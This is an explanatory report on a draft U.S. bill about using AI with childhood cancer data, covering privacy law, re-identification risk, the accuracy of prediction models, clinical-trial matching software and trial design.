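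- The hospital removes names and other direct identifiers but keeps details such as dates and ZIP codes, and the researcher signs an agreement not to identify anyone.
- The hospital de-identifies the data, either by removing 18 kinds of identifier or by having an expert confirm that the risk is very small. HIPAA then no longer applies.

HHS finalized changes to the HIPAA Privacy Rule in November 2026, nearly six years after proposing them (Alder, 2026, *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update*). Hospitals will have 15 days instead of 30 to answer a request for records, and must transfer electronic records to a patient's chosen health app for free (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*). Hospitals must comply by 19 July 2027 (Gayed, 2026, *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records*).

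Faster access will help a parent who wants to get a second opinion or give a child's records to a study, but it won't let the parent stop other uses of those records. HIPAA also usually stops protecting a copy of the records once it reaches an app that isn't run on behalf of the hospital or insurer, so a family can use the faster access to send the data somewhere with weaker safeguards.

For federally funded research involving a child, researchers normally need a parent's permission and the child's assent, meaning active agreement rather than a failure to object. The rules set no minimum age for assent. An ethics board decides which children can understand enough to be asked, and it can let a study go ahead without assent if the study offers an important health benefit available only through research. These rules don't apply when researchers use existing data that they can't readily trace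 to a person. A girl could agree at nine to let a hospital store her tumour and never be told that a company later trained an AI model on data from it.

### Turning 18

In most states, control of health records under HIPAA passes from parents to their child when the child turns 18. A mother who has managed her son's leukaemia records for ten years then needs his permission to get a copy, unless he can't make his own decisions.

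When a child in a study becomes an adult, federal guidance also calls for researchers still using their identifiable information to seek their consent, unless an ethics board waives it. By then, the researchers may have lost touch with the family. They don't need to seek this consent for data without identifiers.

A survivor who objects can withdraw from future sharing, but NIH can't recall genetic data it has already sent to approved researchers. Removing one patient's influence from a trained AI model is even harder and often requires retraining the model. The draft doesn't cover consent at 18 or withdrawal. Both matter more for childhood cancer than for most diseases because the patients may live another 60 years.

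### No new right or penalty

The 2025 order (Federal Register) promises that "patients and parents" will control their health information. The draft promises control to "individuals (or authorized representatives)". The new wording is better because it covers guardians who aren't parents and doesn't imply that parents keep control over an adult survivor's records. But the draft doesn't define "authorized representatives". Using HIPAA's term, "personal representatives", would make clear who qualifies.

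Neither version gives families any new power. The draft doesn't amend HIPAA, let anyone opt out of a use that is already lawful, or set a fine for misuse. The order states that it creates no enforceable right. The draft has no such disclaimer, but a court would be unlikely to infer a right to sue from an instruction that the Secretary "work to ensure" something. Existing penalties would still apply. HHS and state attorneys general enforce HIPAA, and patients can't sue under it.

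Taken literally, "control" would give families much more power than current law does. They could refuse to have a child's case reported to a registry, though registries need a count of every case. HHS would more likely treat compliance with HIPAA as enough control, in which case the promise would change nothing. Congress could make the promise more specific by listing the choices families have, such as the right to refuse commercial AI training on a child's identifiable record.

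### Can someone identify the child?

Researchers have repeatedly identified people in data that had no names. In *Matching Known Patients to Health Records in Washington State Data* (2013), Latanya Sweeney bought a file of the state's hospital stays for $50. The file had no names but included details such as ZIP codes. She compared it with 81 newspaper stories about people who had gone to hospital, and for 35 of the stories (43%), exactly one record matched. Local papers and fundraising pages often describe children with cancer, so the same method could identify these children's records.

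People can also be identified from anonymous DNA data. Surnames and Y chromosomes often both pass from father to son, so Gymrek and colleagues, in *Identifying Personal Genomes by Surname Inference* (2013), searched public genealogy databases for the Y-chromosome profiles of 911 men. They estimated that they could recover the surnames of about 12% of white American men this way. Starting from a few anonymous genomes online, they then used surnames, ages and family trees to identify nearly 50 people.

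Relatives' DNA can expose someone who has never taken a DNA test. *Identity Inference of Genomic Data Using Long-Range Familial Searches* (Erlich et al., 2018) studied 1.28 million customers of a consumer DNA company. About 60% of searches for people of European descent found a third cousin or closer relative, which is often enough to start building a family tree. Sharing a child's genome therefore also reveals information about siblings and cousins who never agreed to share theirs.

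Properly de-identified records are much safer. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam et al., 2011) found 14 published attacks, which on average identified about a quarter of the records. But only one involved health data that met an existing de-identification standard, and it identified two of about 15,000 patients. *Evaluating Re-identification Risks with Respect to the HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Benitez and Malin, 2010) estimated that between 0.01% and 0.25% of a state's residents would be unique after HIPAA's 18 identifiers were removed. The range was 10% to 60% where researchers could keep more detailed dates and places.

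Benitez and Malin's figures understate the risk for a child with a rare tumour because they account for traits such as age, sex and race, but not diagnosis. With about 200 retinoblastoma cases a year nationwide, a state with 2% of the country's children would average about four a year, and adding age and sex could easily narrow those to one child. HIPAA's list of 18 identifiers also doesn't mention DNA sequences by name.

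A doctor's free-text notes can contain a sibling's name or a parent's job, and an AI model can repeat text from its training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues checked 1,800 passages written by GPT-2, an early language model, and found that 604 were copied from its training data. Some contained names and contact details. GPT-2 was trained on web pages rather than medical records, but a model trained on hospital notes could reveal private details in the same way.

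### The argument over wider sharing

Supporters of wider sharing argue that studies of such rare cancers have too few patients to leave any out because of paperwork or refusals. Families who sign consent forms may also differ from those who don't, so a model trained only on their children's records could work badly for other children. The harm from withholding data is also easy to overlook, because nobody can identify the children who would have lived if it had been shared.

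Privacy advocates reply that the children bear the risk of a choice they didn't make. A leaked genome can't be changed the way a password can, and an inherited cancer mutation stays relevant for life. Federal law bars health insurers and most employers from using genetic information against people, but it doesn't cover life, disability or long-term care insurance.

Supporters answer that the best-known attacks mostly used data that anyone could download or buy. NIH releases individual genetic data only to approved researchers, who promise not to identify anyone. Federal confidentiality certificates also restrict disclosure of identifiable data from NIH-funded studies, including in court. This is a good answer for the childhood cancer data that NCI already holds, but a weaker one for subsection (c), which would also use ordinary health records to inform private companies' research and sets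 no access rules for them.

People are less willing to share health data with companies than with university scientists. *Clinical Trial Participants' Views of the Risks and Benefits of Data Sharing* (Mello et al., 2018) surveyed 771 people who had taken part in trials and found that 93% were likely to let university scientists use their data, while 82% were likely to let companies use it. However, these people had already volunteered for research, and parents deciding for a child may be more cautious. Companies develop most new drugs, so excluding them would defeat much of the purpose of sharing records.

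Both sides could accept data visiting, in which researchers work inside the data holder's secure system, because the holder can see what each researcher runs and stop anyone who misuses access. Congress could also add a penalty for deliberately re-identifying a patient. HIPAA doesn't punish an outsider who identifies the patient in a properly de-identified record, so this penalty would give families a new protection without taking records away from researchers.

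## Predicting how a child's cancer will behave and respond

Subsection (b)(4) of the U.S. Congress draft calls for applying AI tools to childhood cancer data to "improve predictive modeling of patient response, disease progression, and treatment toxicity". The aim is to predict whether a treatment will work, whether the cancer will grow or come back, and how much harm the treatment will do. The paragraph also covers turning scans and "multi-omics" data (several kinds of molecular measurement on one patient) into new biomarkers for diagnosis, prognosis and treatment.

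The 2025 order, as printed in the Federal Register, called for AI to "radically improve" these predictions. The bill omits "radically", and the evidence so far supports the more modest wording. Pathologists already use AI to sort brain tumours by type, but most models for predicting a child's outcome are still research projects, and few have been properly tested outside the hospitals that built them.

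### How researchers train and test a model

Researchers train a prediction program on the records of past patients whose outcomes they know. For each child, they give the program facts recorded before the outcome, such as age, gene results and scan measurements, along with the outcome itself, such as whether the tumour came back. The program adjusts its internal settings until its predictions match the outcomes as closely as possible. The researchers then test it on children whose records they did not use in training.

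When a study has few patients, researchers often use cross-validation. They might divide the children into five groups, train the program on four and test it on the fifth, then repeat until every child has been in the test group once.

Three measures of accuracy come up repeatedly. Sensitivity is the share of children with the outcome whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of children without the outcome whom it doesn't flag. For a model that predicts relapse, the area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen child who relapsed a higher risk than a randomly chosen child who didn't. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

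### Will chemotherapy work?

Many children with low-grade glioma, a slow-growing brain tumour, have tumours that surgeons can't fully remove. These children usually start with chemotherapy, but the tumour is still under control after five years in only about half of them. In *Ensemble Models for Predicting Treatment Response in Pediatric Low-Grade Glioma*, Bengtsson, Keles and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from scans taken before treatment which children would benefit from chemotherapy.

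The researchers began with 622 patients from the Children's Brain Tumor Network, a group that shares scans and records for research. Only 105 had received chemotherapy and had all the scans and treatment dates the method needed. One program analysed the scans directly. Another used 102 measurements of the tumour, such as its shape and texture, and 12 clinical facts, such as age, tumour location and the drugs given. They averaged the two programs' predictions.

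The combined model correctly predicted the outcome of chemotherapy for 72 of the 105 children, or 69%. But chemotherapy had failed in 63 of them, so a rule that predicted failure for everyone would have been right 60% of the time. The model also wrongly predicted failure for 24 of the 42 children whose tumours had stayed under control. A doctor who trusted those predictions might have steered these children away from a treatment that worked.

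Even the 42 successes are uncertain. The researchers generally counted chemotherapy as effective if a child's record showed no later progression, however short the follow-up, so some of these tumours may have grown since.

The study is also a clear example of overfitting, which happens when a program fits the quirks of its training patients instead of finding a pattern that holds for others. The program that used tumour measurements and clinical facts was right for every child in its training data, but for only 61% of new patients. It was trained on about 73 children, with 114 facts about each, and when there are more facts than patients, some combination will almost always fit the training data by chance. A version that used only the 12 clinical facts did just as well on new patients (62%), which suggests that the tumour measurements added little.

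Choosing a program's settings can cause the same problem. The researchers tried 1,000 combinations and looked for the one that scored best on separate groups of about 11 children each. In a group that small, one child changes the score by about nine percentage points, so the best combination may have scored highest by chance.

### Will the tumour come back?

Children who have had surgery for a glioma get brain scans for years, whatever their risk of relapse. *Longitudinal Risk Prediction for Pediatric Glioma with Temporal Deep Learning* (Tak, Garomsa and colleagues, April 2025) used these scans to predict whether the tumour would return within a year of the latest scan. The dataset was large for this field, with 3,994 scans from 715 patients.

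Because there were too few patients, the researchers first trained the program on an easier task. They shuffled some of the scan sequences and trained the program to tell whether each sequence was in the right order. The scans' dates showed the correct order, so doctors didn't have to label anything. The researchers got 3,531 practice sequences from 278 patients in Boston. To do the task, the program had to detect changes between scans, which nearly always occur around the remaining tumour or the cavity left by surgery. The researchers then trained the same program to predict relapse.

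A preprint with the same title, which Tak, Garomsa and colleagues posted in June 2024, gives the AUC for each group of test patients.

| Test patients | Number | Latest scan only | Several scans, ordinary training | Several scans, ordering task first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, low-grade glioma | 67 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Children's Brain Tumor Network, low-grade | 61 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
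| RadART (a smaller dataset), low-grade | 35 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Boston, high-grade glioma | 34 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

A single scan was almost useless for predicting relapse of low-grade tumours. The ordering task helped most outside Boston, where a model trained the ordinary way did little better than chance on the network's patients. In the final paper, accuracy improved until the model had three to six scans, so the method can't help much in the first months after surgery.

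The table also shows why results from one hospital may not hold at another. Boston patients typically had eight scans each, while those in the other two low-grade groups had two or three. Boston scans were about six months apart, compared with ten in RadART. Scanners and treatment habits also differ between hospitals. A program can learn these local patterns without anyone noticing, and they don't help it make predictions elsewhere.

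The remedy is external validation, which means testing the finished model, unchanged, on patients from a source that supplied none of its training data. Only the RadART test fully meets that standard. Before the Children's Brain Tumor Network test, the researchers retrained the model on other patients from that network, and the high-grade patients came from the same Boston hospitals as the training data. The RadART test included only 35 patients, so the true AUC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.68 to 0.95.

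This is still the strongest of the prediction studies, because the improvement appeared in all four groups. It compared ways of training AI, though, and didn't test whether the model could beat a specialist who had the same scans and knew the tumour's genetics. Among the network's patients, the model missed 29% of relapses and raised a false alarm in 40% of cases without a relapse. Those error rates are too high for a doctor to cancel a child's scans based on the model's prediction alone.

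### How much harm will treatment do?

Cisplatin, a common chemotherapy drug, can cause permanent hearing loss in as many as 80% of the children who receive it, depending on the treatment plan, according to The Hearing Review's *Machine Learning Tool Predicts a Child's Cisplatin-Induced Hearing Loss Risk*. A team led by Etan Orgel at Children's Hospital Los Angeles built PedsHEAR, a model that anyone can use to estimate a child's risk from routine information.

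The ASCO Post's *Novel Prediction Model for Hearing Loss From Chemotherapy in Pediatric Patients* gives the results for PedsHEAR, which came out in 2025. The model's AUC was 0.79 in the team's own test group and 0.74 and 0.67 in two outside groups. Unlike most models for children with cancer, PedsHEAR has undergone external validation, and its accuracy fell, as usually happens. With an AUC of 0.67, if one child loses hearing and another doesn't, the model would give the first child the higher risk about two times in three.

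When checked on 631 patients, the model rated 22% as low risk, 7% as high risk and 71% as intermediate, so most families would learn little new. Children's Hospital Los Angeles announced that the tool predicts risk "with 95% confidence". That figure almost certainly comes from the 95% confidence intervals in the results, which show how precisely the team measured the model's performance, not how often its predictions are correct.

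Heart damage is harder to predict because it may take decades to appear. The usual cause is a group of drugs called anthracyclines, and most AI research on this damage involves adults. *Cardiotoxicity of Anthracyclines and HER2-Targeted Therapies* describes a model that recognised weak hearts in 989 breast cancer patients from electrical tracings of the heart, with an AUC of 0.93. The model detected existing damage, which is much easier than predicting it. Another model used tracings taken from 1,550 adults before treatment. Over a typical follow-up of 14 months, patients it rated as high risk developed early heart problems at more than three times the rate of those it rated low risk.

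Neither result applies directly to a six-year-old. *Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Cardiology* explains that a normal heart tracing changes as a child grows, and that children's heart disease has different causes from adults'. A model trained on adults could mistake a healthy child's tracing for a sign of disease. Fourteen months of follow-up is also too short to show much about a child's risk of a heart attack at 45.

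Research on children has found weaker signals. *Artificial Intelligence and the Expanding Universe of Cardio-Oncology* cites a 2019 study of 589 children treated with anthracyclines, in which certain small changes in the tracing were associated with a 10% or 17% higher risk of heart muscle disease. Differences in risk this small can help researchers look for a cause, but doctors can't use them to identify which child is in danger.

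### What a warning means for the dose

Suppose a serious side effect harms 5% of children, and a model predicts it with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, which is better than almost any model described here. The table shows the results for 1,000 children.

| | Would have the side effect | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the child | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Model does not flag the child | 5 | 855 | 860 |
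| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 flagged children, or 32%, would have the side effect. This share is called the positive predictive value. It is low because most children would not have the side effect, and a 10% error rate among those 950 children produces 95 false alarms, more than the 45 correct flags.

If doctors gave all 140 children a lower dose, 95 of them would get less treatment for no benefit. If the lower dose prevented all 45 cases but raised the chance of relapse by five percentage points, seven more children would relapse. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the side effect is. Someone who considers one relapse as bad as ten cases of the side effect should accept the lower dose only if it raises the chance of relapse by less than 3.2 percentage points. Doctors often don't know the effect on relapse that precisely, and a lower dose rarely prevents every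 case.

The same warning would be much more useful if acting on it carried little risk. Doctors could give the 140 children extra heart scans, for example. For some children on cisplatin, they can add sodium thiosulfate, which the FDA approved in 2022 to protect hearing in children whose solid tumours have not spread.

Predictive value also rises as the side effect becomes more common. If 40% of children had the side effect, 86% of warnings would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity. Those two figures are therefore not enough to judge a model, and a family should also ask what share of the children it flags go on to develop the side effect.

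### Biomarkers for diagnosis

AI has come furthest in diagnosing brain tumours from DNA methylation, the pattern of chemical tags that the CCDI's free testing also measures. The German Cancer Research Center and Heidelberg University developed the most widely used program. They first trained it on about 2,800 reference tumours and have since added many thousands from adults and children, according to *Methylation profiling in neuropathological tumors diagnosis*.

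The Heidelberg program is a "random forest", a large set of decision trees. Each tree checks the tags at a series of places in the DNA, then votes for a tumour type. The program turns the votes into a score for each type. *From Data to Decision* reports that the developers of the 2018 version also ran it on 1,104 new tumours as they arrived. The World Health Organization now includes methylation in its guidelines for diagnosing brain tumours.

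*Enhancing the accuracy of molecular classification of pediatric CNS tumors*, published in February 2026, compared diagnoses from the Heidelberg program and a similar one from NIH with those made by pathologists. The samples came from 96 children at one hospital, 75 of whom had tumours of the brain or spinal cord. Methylation results agreed with the pathologists for 66 of the 75 (88%) and made the diagnosis more precise for 41 (55%). A more precise diagnosis can change a child's treatment, but the researchers didn't measure whether these children fared better.

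Eleven of the children had abnormal tissue that was not a tumour, and the programs sometimes labelled such tissue as a tumour with high confidence. A pathologist may catch this mistake by examining the tissue under a microscope, so the researchers recommend using the programs alongside pathologists.

Some cases remain difficult for both. *A MAGIBU-based model for pediatric and juvenile CNS tumors* lists tumours in children with genetic syndromes, tumours that have grown after radiotherapy, and samples that contain a lot of inflamed or healthy tissue. The last problem comes partly from sampling, and a better program can't fully make up for a sample with too little tumour in it.

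Scans might help when surgeons can't safely take a tumour sample. *Machine learning in neuroimaging for predicting H3K27M mutations in diffuse midline gliomas* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) covers 16 studies that used scans to predict a mutation found in many deadly brainstem tumours. The studies had 2,357 patients in internal tests and 1,792 in external ones, so researchers can find patients for external tests even when a disease is very rare, if enough hospitals take part.

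### Biomarkers for prognosis and treatment

A prognostic biomarker shows how a patient is likely to fare, while a therapeutic biomarker shows which treatment is likely to help. A child at high risk of relapse, for example, won't necessarily benefit from a stronger drug. Therapeutic biomarkers are harder to establish because researchers have to compare treatments in patients with and without the marker.

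In *Multimodal deep learning improves recurrence risk prediction*, Mahootiha, Tak and colleagues (2024) used scans and clinical data to predict the risk of recurrence after surgery for low-grade glioma. Among children the model rated as low risk, 92% were alive without a relapse or similar event after three years, compared with 31% of those it rated as high risk. These predictions could help doctors decide which children to watch closely. The researchers caution that the model may need training data from more hospitals before it works reliably elsewhere.

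In leukaemia, AI has to compete with a very good existing test. After the first weeks of chemotherapy, laboratories look for surviving leukaemia cells, known as measurable residual disease. In *Pediatric B-Cell Acute Lymphoblastic Leukemia*, a 2026 study of the most common childhood leukaemia, children with residual disease relapsed at about 11 times the rate of those without it, after accounting for genetic risk. The plausible range was wide, from 2.4 to 50 times, because few children relapsed. So few relapses make it hard to measure how well even a simple test predicts them, and a program with hundreds of inputs needs data on far more.

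An AI model for leukaemia is useful only if it improves on predictions made from residual disease and genetics. *Revolutionizing precision oncology* reports that one of the better-known earlier models reached an AUC of 0.904 for relapse and was externally tested on 84 patients. That result is encouraging but doesn't show how many children would have received different, and better, treatment.

Therapeutic biomarkers have the weakest evidence. *TargetPrior*, published in August 2026, describes a system for ranking possible drug targets in acute myeloid leukaemia. It includes a relapse score for children. Those with a high score had worse survival, but the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045, against the usual limit of 0.05). A relapse score is also a prognostic marker. To turn a promising target into a treatment, scientists still have to find a drug that hits it and test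 that drug in patients.

### How rarely researchers test models elsewhere

*Machine learning in paediatric haematological malignancies* (Gurumurthy, Gurumurthy and Gurumurthy, 2024) reviewed 20 AI studies of childhood leukaemia and lymphoma. Only five had external validation.

| Purpose of the model | Studies | With external validation |
|---|---|---|
| Prognosis or relapse | 8 | 4 |
| Response to treatment | 5 | 0 |
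| Toxicity | 5 | 1 |
| Diagnosis or risk of getting the disease | 2 | 0 |

Even 25% is generous. The one toxicity study appears to be of a program that measured body composition on CT scans. Researchers checked its measurements against ones made by people, which is useful but doesn't show whether the program works on another hospital's patients. One of the four prognosis models was externally tested on leukaemia data from The Cancer Genome Atlas, whose leukaemia patients were adults.

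The review covers only blood cancers, and its search for studies dates from February 2024, so the share may have risen since. Newer work on solid tumours has the same difficulty. Bengtsson and colleagues could not find a second set of children with the right scans and records. *Gene Expression Analysis of (Paired) Primary and Relapsed Wilms Tumor Samples*, a 2025 study of a childhood kidney cancer, included 42 patients without a relapse for comparison and even fewer with one. The researchers, at the Princess Máxima Center in the Netherlands, used a public American dataset for their outside test.

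The CCDI could help most here by keeping some hospitals' records hidden from developers and using them to test finished models, which would cost far less than collecting data from new patients. The draft calls only for AI to "improve" predictions and doesn't specify how to check whether it has. Congress could require an outside test of every prediction model built with CCDI money, and publication of the result even if the model failed.

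### From accurate predictions to better care

A model can be accurate on past data and still not help patients. Doctors may ignore it, its warning may come too late, or no better treatment may exist. After external validation, the next steps are to run the model on current patients and then to find out whether those patients do better when doctors use it.

The Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto has gone furthest in this direction, though with a less serious problem. Its model uses data from hospital records, such as heart rate, blood pressure and medications, to predict whether a child with cancer will vomit in the next 96 hours. Children who have vomited once after chemotherapy are more likely to do so again, so pharmacists want to adjust anti-nausea drugs before the first episode. The team spent two years preparing the hospital's records for this kind of work, according to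 SickKids' *AI helps predict and prevent chemotherapy-induced vomiting for kids with cancer*.

The hospital first ran a "silent trial", in which the model made predictions about current patients but staff didn't act on them. The model predicted almost as well for these patients (AUC 0.72) as it had on past records (0.73). SickKids describes the trial as evidence that the model is safe and effective, but it couldn't show that the predictions prevent vomiting, because staff didn't act on them.

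Staff now use the predictions in care. The Hospital for Sick Children's trial registration, *Vomiting Prevention in Children With Cancer*, describes a trial of 1,332 participants that began in March 2025. The main question is whether the model reduces the share of children who vomit within 96 hours. WhichTrial, a trial directory, lists completion in March 2027. Every child in the trial gets a prediction, so there is no comparison group treated at the same time without one. If vomiting falls, better drugs or more attentive staff could be part of the reason.

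No published trial appears to have shown that an AI prediction lengthened the life of a child with cancer. Researchers would have to randomly assign about 1,400 children to care with or without the prediction to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in survival from 85% to 90%. A trial of that size is feasible for the most common childhood leukaemia, but not for a tumour that American doctors diagnose in 200 children a year.

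## Designing trials and finding patients for them

Three items in subsection (b) of the bill concern clinical trials. Paragraph (1) would have the Coordinator look for ways to improve "clinical trial design and access" with AI. Paragraph (5) largely repeats this, adding only patients' outcomes and the use of multimodal data, meaning several kinds of data on the same patient. Congress could merge the two paragraphs without losing anything. Paragraph (3) is otherwise about data infrastructure, but one clause calls for using AI "to better select participants".

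"Better select" is ambiguous. Matching software looks for every child who meets a trial's rules, so it would bring more children into trials. A prediction model could pick the children most likely to respond to a drug, which would allow a smaller trial but exclude other children. Few such models have had outside testing, so matching is the safer reading for now.

### How children join trials now

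Most families hear about a trial from their child's oncologist. When a child is newly diagnosed, hospital staff check whether the Children's Oncology Group has a trial open there for that cancer and whether the child is eligible, then ask the parents for permission to enroll the child.

Finding a trial is harder when a cancer comes back. The best option may then be an early-phase trial, which tests the safety and dose of a new drug, often at only a few hospitals. The Children's Oncology Group directs patients who found no drug through Pediatric MATCH to its own early-phase programme, a neuroblastoma network, drug companies' trials and the Pediatric Brain Tumor Consortium. The consortium has since lost its federal support. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Pediatric MATCH*, parents can also search for trials on the institute's website or call its information service.

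Children with cancer join trials far more often than adults do. *Increasing the efficiency of trial-patient matching* (Ni, Wright and colleagues, 2015) reports that 127 of 215 cancer patients (59%) at Cincinnati Children's Hospital joined at least one of 55 trials between December 2009 and October 2011. *From matching to facilitation* reports that fewer than 5% of adults with cancer worldwide join a trial. The Cincinnati figures are old and come from one research hospital.

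Some children have no suitable trial, or are ineligible because of their age, earlier treatment or organ function. Others are never offered a trial. CancerNetwork's *What Limits Pediatric Oncology Trial Access for Marginalized Families?* (2026) describes a survey in which Black and Hispanic parents trusted their child's doctors and were largely willing to enrol. The doctors more often saw barriers, such as a family's trouble paying for basic needs. A doctor who assumes that a poor family can't manage a trial may not mention it.

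Genetic testing can also lead children to trials. The CCDI's Molecular Characterization Initiative tests tumours for free, and according to HHS, 11% of the children it profiled entered a trial because of their results. That figure probably covers only the 749 patients whose results NCI's partners reviewed, which would mean about 80 children entered trials.

HHS doesn't say how many of the other 89% missed a trial they could have joined. Many would not have needed one, because standard treatment was likely to work for them. Others had no mutation that an available drug targets. Better matching would help only the patients who didn't find a trial that suited them.

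### How AI matches a child to a trial

TrialGPT 2.0 is an NIH system for matching patients to clinical trials. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (Fang, Jin et al., 2026) describes its design and tests. A doctor might use it to look for trials for a nine-year-old girl whose rhabdomyosarcoma has returned.

The software first searches her records, or a summary her doctor has written, for the facts that determine which trials she can join, such as her diagnosis, gene results and past treatment. It also needs a list of open trials. If the list has more than 1,500, the software makes a shortlist of trials whose descriptions share words with her record or have a similar meaning.

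It then turns each trial's eligibility rules into checks. A rule might exclude anyone who has had chemotherapy in the past 21 days, so the software finds the date of her last dose and counts the days. It sorts the results into reasons she qualifies, reasons she doesn't and missing information. A missing kidney test lowers the software's confidence but doesn't normally rule her out, because the doctor can order one.

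Next, the software scores every trial from 0 to 100 and ranks the trials by score. It labels scores above 90 "Highly Recommended", scores from 80 to 90 "Possible Match" and lower scores "Low Fit". Each hospital can set its own priorities, for example by ranking trials of a treatment above studies that only collect data.

Finally, a clinician checks the reasons against the record and decides which trials are worth discussing with the family. A trial might offer the girl less than standard treatment would, even if she meets its rules. If the family is interested, the trial's staff still have to confirm that she qualifies.

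### How well matching works

Fang and colleagues tested the system on 188 past cases from four services. In 88% of cases, clinicians would recommend the trial it ranked first, and in 91% they would recommend at least one of its top ten. The clinicians reviewed only trials that the system had rated highly, so these figures don't show how many good trials it missed.

A stricter test compared each of 100 patients referred to NCI against the same nine trials, so clinicians could judge all 900 combinations. Two clinicians each reviewed half the patients with the software's help and half without it. A serious error here means rating a clearly unsuitable trial as highly recommended, or the reverse.

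| | Software alone | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the final consensus | 89.0% | 94.2% | 94.0% |
| Serious errors in 900 decisions | 11 | 16 | 5 |
| Average decision time per patient | – | 130 seconds | 58 seconds |

The software cut decision time by 55% and serious errors by about two-thirds, but it didn't raise overall agreement. The comparison also favours the clinicians, because their own answers helped to form the consensus. The software saved only 71 seconds per patient, and the measured time excluded reading the patient's history. It could save more time where a doctor has hundreds of trials to consider.

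The most impressive result comes from live cases at the University of Illinois Cancer Center. Between February and July 2026, the software and the centre's staff searched separately for trials for 27 patients, and a board of specialists chose from both lists. The board recommended 54 trials. The software alone had found 37 of them, the staff alone had found nine, and both had found the other eight. With the software, the number of patients with at least one recommended trial rose from 11 to 21.

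The board recommended only 45 of the software's 339 suggestions. Another 282 were for trials the patient could probably have joined but the specialists thought unsuitable or less useful, and the other 12 were for trials the patient couldn't join. The software also missed good options by applying rules too literally. It rejected one patient for a trial of first treatments because the record showed earlier chemotherapy. The specialists realised that doctors had given those drugs after mistaking the lung tumour for the spread of another cancer, so the lung cancer was effectively untreated.

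General chatbots are worse than TrialGPT 2.0 at finding suitable trials. Fang and colleagues wrote descriptions of 126 fictional patients, each designed to fit a particular NIH trial. TrialGPT 2.0 ranked the intended trial in its top ten for 70% of the patients, compared with 43% for ChatGPT-5.5 Thinking and 21% for Gemini-3.5 Flash. Newer chatbots may do better, but a parent who gets a list from one should still ask the oncologist whether any trials are missing.

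None of these results is specific to children. The clearest test in children is still the one at Cincinnati, where Ni and colleagues used an older program that matched medical terms in records with those in trial rules. To find every child who had enrolled, a doctor would have had to review 163 patients per trial without the program and 24 with it, a reduction of 85%. Only 12.6% of the matches it suggested were actual enrolments, so the doctor would still have spent most of the review checking wrong matches.

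Ni and colleagues also report that, for the 127 children who had joined a trial, the program cut the number of trials to review per child from 42 to four. For all 215 patients, the number fell to 19, because a doctor would have to go through the program's whole list before concluding that a child had no match. The figure of 19 is more realistic, since nobody knows in advance which children will have a match.

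Two newer tools are meant for children. FindATrial's *A tool to match children with relapsed cancer to clinical trials* describes GEARBOx, an NIH-funded project at the University of Chicago that uses genetic information to match children whose cancer has returned or resisted treatment to clinical trials. Penn State reports that Beat Childhood Cancer, a research consortium, has adopted an AI platform to help families find and understand its trials.

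Many published results on matching give little evidence of how well it works in real clinics. *A systematic review of trial-matching pipelines using large language models* (2025) covers 31 studies, 16 of which used only synthetic patient data. Fang and colleagues used real patients but didn't track whether they enrolled. To find out whether AI is improving access, the CCDI would need to measure what share of children are offered a trial, what share join, and how long they wait after diagnosis or relapse. It would also need the same figures from before hospitals adopted the software.

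### Using past patients as a comparison group

AI can also help researchers design trials. They can apply proposed eligibility rules to the records of past patients, then loosen one rule at a time to see how many more patients would qualify and whether their survival would differ. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes a program, Trial Pathfinder, that does this. A rule is worth dropping if it excludes many children without making the trial safer or its result clearer.

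A bigger change would be to give fewer children the standard treatment only for comparison. In a randomized trial, researchers randomly assign children to the new treatment or the standard one, so the two groups should be alike apart from the treatment. In an externally controlled trial, patients from outside the trial replace some or all of the standard-treatment group. They may be past patients or current ones treated elsewhere.

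The simplest version compares the results of one group of children with a fixed figure from the past. A better version uses individual records to match each child in the trial with past patients of the same age, disease stage and tumour type. AI could extract those details from old notes, but only if someone recorded them, so the gaps in the CCDI's treatment and outcome data matter here too.

### How many children a trial needs

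Suppose 60% of children with a certain cancer go two years without a relapse, death or other serious setback (their two-year event-free survival). Researchers hope a new treatment will raise this to 75%. They want an 80% chance of detecting such an improvement (the trial's power) and use the usual two-sided 5% test, which has a 5% chance of finding a difference in either direction when none exists.

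For a randomized trial with two equal groups, the standard formula for the number of children in each group is:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.675 × 0.325) + 0.84 × √(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25)]² ÷ 0.15² ≈ 152

The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The average of the two survival rates is 0.675, and 0.15 is the difference between them. For a single group compared with a fixed 60%, the formula becomes:

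n = [1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40) + 0.84 × √(0.75 × 0.25)]² ÷ 0.15² ≈ 78

The randomized trial therefore needs 304 children and the single-arm trial 78. If 50 children enrol each year, recruitment takes about six years for the randomized trial and just over a year and a half for the single-arm one. Both then need another two years to follow the last child. The single-arm trial needs fewer children because it has no second group and its calculation takes the 60% as exact.

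Better matching would shorten recruitment only a little if most eligible children already enrol. Raising enrolment from 50 to 60 children a year, for example, would cut recruitment for the randomized trial from six years to five.

### What happens if the historical rate is wrong

The single-arm trial counts as a success if at least 56 of the 78 children (72%) reach two years without an event. That threshold is right only if 60% of the same children would have done so on standard treatment. The table shows how often the trial would succeed under different conditions.

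| True rate on standard treatment | Real effect of the new treatment | Chance the trial "succeeds" |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | None | 2% |
| 65% | None | 13% |
| 70% | None | 42% |
| 60% | 15 points better | 79% |
| 50% | 15 points better | 13% |

If care has improved since the historical patients were treated, and 70% of today's children would do well without the drug, a useless drug has a 42% chance of looking effective. If the trial attracts sicker children, a good drug will usually look like a failure.

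Enrolling more children makes the false success more likely. With 200 children and a true rate of 70%, the useless drug would pass about 84% of the time, because a larger trial measures the 70% more precisely but still compares it with the wrong number. A randomized trial avoids this problem because the children given standard treatment would also do better than expected.

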